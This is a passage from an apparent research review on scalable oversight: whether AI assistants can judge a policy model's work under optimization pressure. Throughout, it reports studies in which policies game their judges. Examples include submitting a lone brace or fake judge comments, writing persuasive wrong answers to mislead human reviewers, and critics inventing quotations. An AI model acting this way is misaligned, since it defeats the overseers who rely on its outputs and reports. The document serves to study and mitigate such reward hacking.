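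Self-evaluation therefore still depended on an outside judge, though the training needed about a quarter as many calls to it as the pass-or-fail method. This evidence comes from one small model and two artificial games. It agrees with the work on proofs and critiques that one network can learn both to produce and to judge, but that learning one does not reliably teach it the other.

### Tasks without an answer key

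Nearly all these methods require a way to tell which outputs are right. Mathematics problems have answers, games have outcomes, and experts can mark a contest proof. People most want assistants for work that has no such standard, where both the training and the measurements are less reliable. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, such as being able to recognize great prose but not write it. They note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so it is hard to say how large such a gap is or whether it is growing.

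*S2J* ran into this problem when it extended its method to tasks such as creative writing. These tasks had no correct answer to check the model's own attempt against, so a second reward model scored it. The training raised the judge's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points on a test of picking the correct response and by 3.9 points on a similar test of picking the response people preferred. Even a perfect score on the second test would mean only that the judge agreed with people, who may be wrong about work they cannot evaluate.

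In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the effect on oversight depends on whether models lag at producing open-ended work or at judging it. A policy that is bad at open-ended work may also be less dangerous there. It would be worse if a policy became persuasive and productive at such work while nobody had a reliable way to train its judge. Leike's team ran into that difficulty in 2025, when it made little progress on techniques for overseeing fuzzy tasks.

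Planting bugs in code, as was done to train CriticGPT, partly makes up for the lack of an answer key because the flaw is known in advance. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed less about the quality of critiques when nobody had planted a bug, and that critics trained only on unaltered code were much worse. The method extends to any work that people can reliably make worse, for example by deleting a control group from an experiment or inserting a false citation into a report. Planting a known flaw in a research strategy is much harder when experts disagree about whether the change has made it worse.

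## What training against the assistant does

Premise 2 of Leike's argument is that developers can give the assistant whatever later training adds to the policy. Even if the assistant starts as an exact copy of the policy, training will make the two differ, because it rewards them for different things. The policy earns reward when its work passes, so every update makes it a little more likely to produce work the assistant approves, including work with flaws the assistant misses. Researchers call the strength of this push optimization pressure.

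Training pushes the policy to exploit the assistant's errors harder than it pushes the assistant to fix them. The policy gets a score for every output without human labor, but the assistant learns only from cases where someone has established the right verdict, and these tend to leave out the cases it most needs. When a flaw gets past both the assistant and the person it advises, the policy is rewarded and the assistant isn't corrected, because nobody knows about the flaw.

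### Selecting for missed flaws

The simplest form of optimization pressure is selection, which involves no training. Suppose 5 percent of a policy's outputs contain a flaw that raises the score if the assistant misses it, such as a skipped step that makes a proof look elegant. If the assistant misses only 2 percent of these flaws, a single output has a one in a thousand chance of containing a missed flaw.

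Now a developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If f is the share of outputs with such a flaw and m is the share of flaws that the assistant misses, the chance that at least one of the n outputs contains a missed flaw is

$$1-(1-fm)^n$$

If a missed flaw always beats sound work, this is also the chance that the winning output contains one.

| Flaws the assistant misses | 1 output | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 5,000 outputs |
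| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.02% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

An assistant that catches 98 percent of flaws therefore gives almost no protection when an output is chosen from among 5,000. Its miss rate would have to fall a hundredfold to reduce the risk to 1 percent for 1,000 outputs.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. In practice, a policy may make the same mistake in most of its answers to one question and in none of its answers to another, which would concentrate the risk in some questions. The calculation also assumes that a missed flaw raises an output's score enough for it to be selected. Many missed flaws do not raise the score, so selection does not favor them.

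Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied policies that learn to fool a model that judges their answers to mathematics problems. Some judges mark an answer as correct when it consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers calculated an exposure score for each such trick, which is the same product as in the selection example:

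$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot \hat p\cdot \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers per training step, p̂ is how often the policy produces the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. The policy almost never produced these tricks on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them at chosen rates. In the main experiments, policies learned to exploit a trick in 12 runs. The first trick they learned to exploit had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only 6.

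The experiments used 256 answers per step, so the flaw in the selection example would have an exposure of 0.26 rewards per step. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take off. The tricks that were first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took off. Earning that many at 0.26 per step would take roughly 900 to 3,100 steps, or fewer if the rate rose along the way, as it did in the experiments. A rare flaw that stays harmless through a short training run can therefore take over if training continues for longer.

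Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so it reinforces an accepted trick most when the honest attempts have failed. This is a concern for plans that rely on assistants, since people need them most for hard problems.

### How far a policy can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this pressure continues. They used a large reward model as the ground truth because human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked both scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

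They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true score followed one formula when they picked the best of n outputs and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

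Here α describes the initial gain from optimization and β how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of n outputs would work best at d = 2, where n is about 150. At d = 4, where n is about 24 million, the chosen output would be no better than one taken at random.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not noticeably increase overoptimization. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

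The models in that study are long obsolete, but later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences. The problem therefore persists even without a separate reward model acting as the judge.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, K the KL divergence the policy may spend, σ the spread in true quality among outputs, and p the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt, then the average gain in true quality is at most

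$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more pressure cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Doubling the pressure a judge can usefully support would require roughly squaring the number of comparisons. With p set to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37 percent. The measured gains grew with the amount of data roughly as the formula predicts.

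The proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about outputs that do not appear in them. An assistant built from a capable base model can often judge such outputs anyway. For example, it can check a proof it has never seen. The limit probably matters most for questions of taste, where the assistant has little evidence besides past human judgments.

### When the judge shares the policy's base model

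Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues each included a policy and a reward model of the same size from the same model family, but they had trained those reward models to predict a larger reward model's preferences. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) instead used ordinary chat models as judges. In one pairing, both models came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the policy fine-tuned to solve school mathematics problems and the judge to follow general instructions. The judge saw a problem and a solution and had to say whether the final answer was correct, without writing out any reasoning. After 150 steps of training against the judge, it accepted 99 percent of the policy's answers to new problems, up from 78 percent, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 61 to 43 percent.

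A judge with 7 billion parameters performed better. The same policy's accuracy stayed at 61 percent, although the judge's acceptance rate rose from 66 to 78 percent. In one answer the judge accepted, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded the policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the policy had room to improve.

How deeply a policy fooled its judge tracked how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. These results do not show that the judge's lead over the policy is what matters, since in two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner. With only 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, but the one based on the judge's initial ability fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the policy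 made little difference.

If this is right, matched capability is the wrong target. Two matched models could be safe on an easy task and unsafe on a hard one, because the assistant's skill at the task would matter more than whether it matches the policy. Better base models would help on any fixed set of problems, but developers tend to give better models harder problems.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a related failure without training anything. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last drafts had become worse.

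A copy of the judge that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones, so shared weights were not enough to make the judge's scores drift from human ratings. The drift appeared when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier drafts and comments. When one could see more of this history than the other, the drift was no longer statistically significant. The drift was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

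Both models are out of date, and there were only 23 essays for each setting. But the result suggests a drawback of Christiano's two-headed design, in which the supervisor receives everything the planner receives. Shared context gives the assistant information it would otherwise lack, but it may also lead the assistant to misread the task in the same way as the planner. Unlike Pan and colleagues' judge, Christiano's supervisor would at least be trained on people's judgments of its accuracy.

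### Errors that look right to people

An assistant advises a person, who might reject what a judge working alone would accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can get flaws past people too. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

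Reviewers then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved more of the trained models' work, though it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent. For wrong answers about stories, it rose from 41 to 65 percent with one of the two reward models. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers, and their programs were harder to read. Some faulty programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

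A probe that had detected planted faults in another model almost perfectly did no better than chance here. This may be because the training rewarded persuasive errors that the network never represented as deception. If so, even the weak version of the capability-match claim, which covers only flaws the policy represents internally, would not apply to those errors.

The story results are much less secure than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models were never given the stories, and that the policy was given excerpts so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. They reran one version of the experiment with the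 full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, in which the policy was also given only part of some problems. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their result shows that this incentive depends heavily on whether the evaluator has the information to recognize a good answer. If it does, honest work may be the easiest way to earn a high score.

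### Keeping the assistant up to date

The obvious remedy is to keep training the assistant on the policy's newest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals, and each new one is as good as the first was at the start, the true score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

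The formula then peaks at k times the original distance, where the gain is k times as large. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expected it to hold only up to some value of k.

*Cooper* (2025) describes a case where updating the reward model made a large difference. A policy trained against a fixed reward model reached 58 percent on a mathematics test, then fell below 52 percent at around step 120, as its training rewards rose sharply to nearly the maximum. With a reward model updated along with the policy, accuracy kept improving and rewards stayed at about half the maximum.

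Fixing a known weakness has limited effect. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one trick, and the policy switched to another. Exposure correctly predicted the next trick in three of the four runs.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to keep up with such changes automatically. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counseling conversations and on short stories. Every five steps, another language model searched 32 recent outputs for patterns that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote a penalty for any new one it found. A third model applied the penalties.

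Without penalties, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. About 60 percent of counseling replies began with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. With penalties, the policies improved for longer and ended with better benchmark scores. For example, the average score on the counseling benchmark late in training was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had discovered did not prevent reward hacking, and the penalties still helped after retraining.

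The word "galactic" also shows why an assistant needs to see many outputs together. A critic that reads one story has no reason to object to the word, because only a comparison of stories across prompts can show that the policy has found something the reward model scores highly.

### Training the two against each other

Developers can also reward the assistant for finding flaws in the policy's current work. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*'s method, a generator writes an output and a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside validator checks that one point. If the critic is right, it earns the reward, and if not, the generator does. For a task s, output a and proposed check c, with R = 1 if the output passes, the game is

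$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

A perfect critic would always find a flaw if there was one, so the generator could win only with flawless work.

In the biography experiments, the generator and critic started from the same model. In the experiments on programs, Wu and colleagues compared a critic that kept training with one whose weights stayed fixed. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39 percent. The fixed critic had started to repeat small variations on its earlier tests, and the generator had learned to avoid them.

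For biographies, the two critics led to almost the same accuracy score. Both generators wrote fewer false statements than before training, but the one trained against the fixed critic also wrote fewer true statements, while the one trained against the critic that kept learning wrote more. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training made the biographies slightly less accurate.

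The validator therefore supplies information that neither model has. For biographies, it checked statements against Wikipedia. On most tasks where people want an assistant, they would have to do the validation themselves or give it to another model.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the method without a source of truth. At Google DeepMind, they trained a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the policy trained alone, it learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's verdicts became less and less reliable, and accuracy declined after an early peak.

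The researchers then had the same network play two roles. Alice solved the problem, Bob criticized her solution, and Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not get. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The policy without a critic had peaked at 72.6 percent, and one trained on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train along with Alice did not help. This is good evidence that an assistant made from the policy can restrain a policy that would otherwise exploit a weaker judge.

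However, Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle flaw. When they made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

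These two studies differ mainly in how they reward a false accusation. Wu and colleagues' critic earned nothing if the validator rejected its complaint. Bob earned a reward whenever the judge believed him, so both players were now trained to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. An assistant can thus judge solutions as well as the policy does and still fail to help the evaluator.

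### When joint training settles and when it cycles

Two models that train against each other may also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the policy can hide flaws either in a program or in its documentation, and the assistant has to divide its attention between them. If the assistant concentrates on the program, the policy moves its flaws to the documentation. When the assistant shifts its attention to the documentation, the policy moves them back.

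Let x measure how far the policy favors the program over the documentation as a hiding place, and y how far the assistant favors the program when it searches. Both are zero for an even split. The assistant gains xy and the policy loses the same amount. If both improve their own results in steps of size η, then

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Under the last equation, the pair gets further from an even split with every step. The assistant keeps learning to catch flaws that the policy has just stopped producing.

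A small pull back toward the even split changes this. If each step also shrinks x and y in proportion to a constant c, the distance changes by a new factor:

$$x'^2+y'^2=\big[(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)$$

The two now settle if the step size η is less than 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.1, η has to be below about 0.2. In real training, a penalty for moving away from a balanced starting model might provide such a pull, and a lower learning rate means smaller steps. Testing the assistant on old flaws as well as new ones could also keep it from forgetting the old ones. Networks with billions of weights will not follow this simple model exactly.

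Settling is not the same as becoming honest. At the even split, the policy still hides flaws in both places. It has a reason to stop only if honest work pays better. If the assistant catches a share q of the flaws, a missed flaw gains g compared with honest work, and a caught one loses l, that requires

$$q\,l>(1-q)\,g$$

If half of the flaws are caught, any penalty larger than the gain from an uncaught flaw is enough to deter the policy. But when a task is too hard for the policy to do properly, it would get little reward for honest work, so a caught flaw leaves it barely worse off. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited the judge on this kind of task.

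Two models can keep a steady win rate against each other while both are still changing, so Kenton and colleagues had each version of Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first and then seemed to level off after about 40 percent of training, with no clear cycles. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable. The test compared versions only 5 percent of the training run apart, so it could have missed a slower cycle.

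### Limiting the pressure

Developers can instead stop before the policy has found the assistant's weaknesses. In the selection example, choosing among 10 outputs rather than 1,000 reduces the risk from 63 to 1 percent. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty helped about as much as stopping early, and did not let the policy achieve a higher true score at a given distance from that starting point.

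It is hard to know when to stop training. The researchers in these experiments could watch true accuracy peak and then decline, but people who need an assistant usually cannot measure it. An audit like that of Lyu and colleagues could give some warning if the developer already knows which tricks to look for, but it predicts only the first trick to become common. In several runs a different trick later became dominant, sometimes one whose exposure before training had been too low to cause concern.

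Another way to test how much pressure an arrangement can withstand is to reward the policy for cheating. Researchers did this in 2025 with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gave a one-word clue, and a program guessed words in order of their similarity to it, stopping if it guessed a forbidden word. The true score was the number of good words guessed. The overseer was another program with a deliberate weakness. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four forbidden words, and a biased one underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue.

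In some runs, a second model trained alongside the first and pointed out forbidden words that the guesser might choose too soon. To encourage cheating, the researchers increased the first model's reward whenever the flawed overseer rated it higher than a flawless overseer would have. The table shows the results without and with this incentive.

| Oversight | True score | Overseer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
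| Negligent overseer alone | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Negligent overseer with critic | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Biased overseer alone | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Biased overseer with critic | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

The critic almost completely made up for negligence, because the overseer no longer had to search for the forbidden words. It was less effective against bias, because the overseer still misjudged some of the critiques. The difference between the arrangements was much clearer when cheating was rewarded than in ordinary training. With the negligent overseer, for instance, adding a critic improved the true score by 1.14 when cheating was rewarded, but by only 0.17 in ordinary training.

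The models were small, and the researchers had built the overseer's weaknesses themselves, so they knew that a critic could make up for the overseer's negligence. They also rewarded only the first model for cheating. A harder test would also reward the critic for misleading the overseer.

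## What unequal compute, tools and context do

Premise 2 of Leike's argument also covers resources. Two copies of a model can have identical weights and still differ in what they can do. One may have an hour to think while the other has a minute, or one may run programs, make hundreds of attempts and read files that the other never receives. Developers can remove some of these differences easily. Removing others takes nearly as much effort as the original work, and a few can't be removed with any amount of resources.

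### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its programming models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, with separate training for each task. Like Leike, Trębacz and colleagues expect the model to improve at both tasks together. They still watch for signs that reviewing has lost its advantage over writing, or that the model has learned to get around its own checks.

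Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but it leaves out code elsewhere that the change may affect. If a change makes a function return a time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the diff can look correct even though another file still treats the number as seconds. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all the project's files) and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Training specifically for review improved the results further.

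OpenAI also had to choose between recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, and precision, the share of its comments that are correct. It deliberately gave up some recall, because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In its formula, a comment is worth making only if

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}>0$$

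Suppose a developer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20. For a bug that would take an hour to deal with later, the reviewer should comment only if it is at least 37.5 percent likely to be right. For a bug that would take ten hours, 5 percent is enough. A review with no comments may therefore mean that the model detected a possible bug whose likelihood fell below the threshold.

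By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day, and all of OpenAI's own. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written code.

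Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on the model's code as on people's. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge. The percentages measure what developers did with the reviewer's comments, so they don't account for bugs it missed. If Codex learned to write bugs that its reviewer overlooks, the 46 percent might not change. A better sign is that fewer pull requests needed bug fixes after merging, though that covers only bugs that somebody has since found.

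### Thinking time

A developer has good reason to let the policy think for a long time about a hard problem, but also to want the review back quickly. A copy of the policy that has to review the work quickly will tend to miss flaws that take many steps of inference to notice, such as a bug that appears only when two distant parts of a program run at the same time.

OpenAI tested the effect of compute by having GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different thinking budgets. The code had known issues, which an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the model found a large share of the serious issues. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms. However, the model found fewer of the known issues in code written by Codex than in human code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The test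 included only issues that a reviewer had already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. It is good evidence that a quick review is worth having, but little evidence of how many flaws such a review misses.

Longer reasoning helped more in other studies. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade every step in 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent competition problems, many of which asked for proofs. They had other models grade the same steps and scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Switching the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5's score rose by 12 percent of its starting value.

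Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (*Aletheia*, January 2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. They varied how long the models could reason during training. The table gives the percentage of lists on which each model chose correctly, averaged over four test sets. Guessing would score 32 percent.

| Size of the verifier | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
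| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| 14 billion parameters | 62.7 | 68.9 | 80.5 |

The largest verifier gained almost 18 points from the longest budget, and the smallest gained fewer than 7. If this pattern continues, holding an assistant to a short budget will reduce its accuracy more as models improve. Equalizing the time also takes more compute. For the largest verifier, each training step used more than four times as much with the longest budget as with the shortest. These verifiers are small, and the gains come from both longer reasoning and training the model to use it.

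### Repeated passes

Instead of one long review, a developer can pay for many short ones. If a single pass finds a given flaw 10 percent of the time and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of n passes finds it is

$$1-0.9^{\,n}$$

Ten passes find the flaw about 65 percent of the time and 20 find it about 88 percent, while reaching 99 percent takes 44. In practice the passes are not fully independent, because copies of one model often miss the same flaws.

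The calculation also counts the flaw as found if even one pass reports it. A majority vote would almost certainly miss the flaw, because if each of 20 passes has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that more than half of them do is less than one in a million. Voting corrects occasional errors by a judge that is usually right, but it doesn't help with flaws that the judge usually misses, which are the ones an assistant most needs help with.

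This may explain why repeated judging has helped little in experiments. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick passes by gpt-oss-20B and found almost no improvement, but one slow pass by the same model raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so a judge needs time to follow the steps in order. In *Aletheia*, voting brought modest gains that could not make up for a short reasoning budget. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy levels off after three to five votes, because more votes cannot correct an error the judge makes consistently.

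Acting on any single report avoids the problem with voting but multiplies the false alarms. If each pass has a 2 percent chance of objecting to sound work, 20 passes will raise at least one false alarm a third of the time, and someone has to check it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two rules on simulated customer-service cases, using three passes by a 14-billion-parameter judge. The majority vote caught 16 percent of the replies that contained an invented promise, and acting on any report caught 36 percent, while false alarms rose from 1 to 2 per 100 sound cases. The trade looks good only because the judge seldom raised false alarms to begin with.

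### Search over many attempts

A policy may write hundreds of solutions and submit only one. The assistant may not need to repeat all that work, which would take far too much compute. Suppose the policy makes 300 attempts and a review pass uses a tenth as much compute as an attempt. Twenty passes over the submitted solution then use as much compute as two attempts, less than 1 percent of the policy's total. This is the best case for the view that judging takes little compute. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about code, where finding a correct change often takes a broad search but showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks.

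Searching changes which flaws are left. Suppose the policy reviews each of its own attempts 20 times and discards any attempt in which a pass finds a flaw. A flaw that one pass finds 10 percent of the time survives this filter 12 percent of the time, while a subtler flaw that one pass finds 1 percent of the time survives 82 percent of the time. If the two were equally common at first, 87 percent of the flaws that reach the assistant are of the subtler kind. Another 20 passes would find such a flaw only 18 percent of the time. Finding it 65 percent of the time would take about 105 passes, compared with 10 for the more obvious flaw. That still takes much less compute than the search, but an assistant whose developer had tested it on unfiltered work would do far worse than the test suggested. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model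 that produces the work changes. It makes sense to do the same when that model starts to search more.

The assistant cannot find some flaws in the submitted work, however long it studies it. Suppose an automated researcher runs 200 analyses on data that contain no real effect, and counts a result as significant when it would arise by chance 5 percent of the time. About ten of the analyses will appear to show an effect. The researcher can write up one of them without a single error, but the paper is misleading because it leaves out the other 199. A second copy of the model cannot know about those analyses unless someone kept a log.

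Even when every attempt is available, the assistant may have trouble telling which are good. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. For 98.9 percent of the tasks, at least one attempt on the benchmark's public leaderboard had succeeded. The researchers had GPT-5.5 attempt each task five times and used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick the best attempt. A random pick would have succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, and a perfect judge's pick 92.1 percent. Gemini's picks succeeded 86.5 percent of the time, which is a little over a third of the possible gain.

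A judge with special training may do better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a judge with only 4 billion parameters that was trained on agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. When choosing among attempts that Kwok and colleagues had collected on the same benchmark, Scout reached 90.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Scout's training examples came from similar tasks, and its lead was much smaller on a benchmark of software repairs.

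Comparing attempts has its own cost. There are 44,850 ways to pair up 300 attempts. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a tournament. It first compares each of N attempts with two others, then compares every attempt with the k leaders, for a total of

$$N+k(N-k)+\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. With 300 attempts and three leaders, that is 1,194. Each comparison in their main experiments averages eight scores on each of three criteria, so the whole tournament would take almost 29,000 scoring calls.

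### Tools

An agent can compile a program, query a database or run a simulation. An assistant that can only read has to predict what those tools would have returned. Christiano's two-headed design avoids this problem by giving both heads every result, but an ordinary reviewer sees only the results it is given and those from tools it is allowed to run.

For short programs, careful reading can replace much of what a tool provides. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had their verifiers choose among 16 solutions to each of 1,055 programming problems. A random choice was right 15.6 percent of the time, the best verifier 24.8 percent, and running the programs gave 26.2 percent, so reading captured most of the benefit of running them. But contest programs are short and self-contained. In a large codebase, a line's effect can depend on a dozen files and on the settings of the computer that runs it, which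 is presumably why OpenAI found that its reviewer needed the repository and the ability to run code.

Access to tools does not help every judge. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing long tasks with desktop software. They had annotators do pairs of closely related tasks and then swapped the instructions, so many recordings show competent work on a task slightly different from the one in the instruction. In one recording, the instruction specifies a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon and does everything else correctly.

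Some judges received the whole recording at once, as a series of small screenshots. Others were agents that could open files and choose which screenshots to view. With tools, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the harder tasks rose from 68.6 to 80.9 percent, while the accuracy of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6 to 70.4 percent. The two setups differ in more than tools, so Lù and colleagues do not attribute the changes to any one component. One possible reason is that a judge with tools has to decide where to look. A typical recording had 121 steps, and GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots while Qwen opened about 6. A developer who gives the assistant the policy's tools may also have to train it to use them to investigate.

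Some tools are also hard to share. A reviewer that runs code needs a safe copy of the environment, and someone has to build it and keep it current. The policy's experiment may have used up a laboratory's only sample. A live database may have changed since the policy queried it, so the same query returns a different answer.

### Context

An assistant often receives only the policy's final output. If a flawed run and a sound run end with the same output, such an assistant cannot tell them apart, whatever its ability.

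Mohammadi built a test around such cases. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the original. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

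$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\text{flag}(\text{faulty run}_i)-\text{flag}(\text{clean run}_i)\Big)$$

Here a flag is 1 if the judge objects and 0 if it doesn't, so a judge that cannot tell the runs apart scores zero. The judge was always Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but Mohammadi varied what it saw and what the prompt told it to assess.

| What the judge saw | What it had to assess | Δ when the reply was unchanged |
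| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and reply | The reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Each step | About 0 |
| Every step | The reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Each step | 1.00 |

In an ordinary test, the judge that saw only the reply (the first row) had seemed to do much better. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often. A developer who measured only how many faulty runs it flagged would have wrongly concluded that it could tell them from clean ones.

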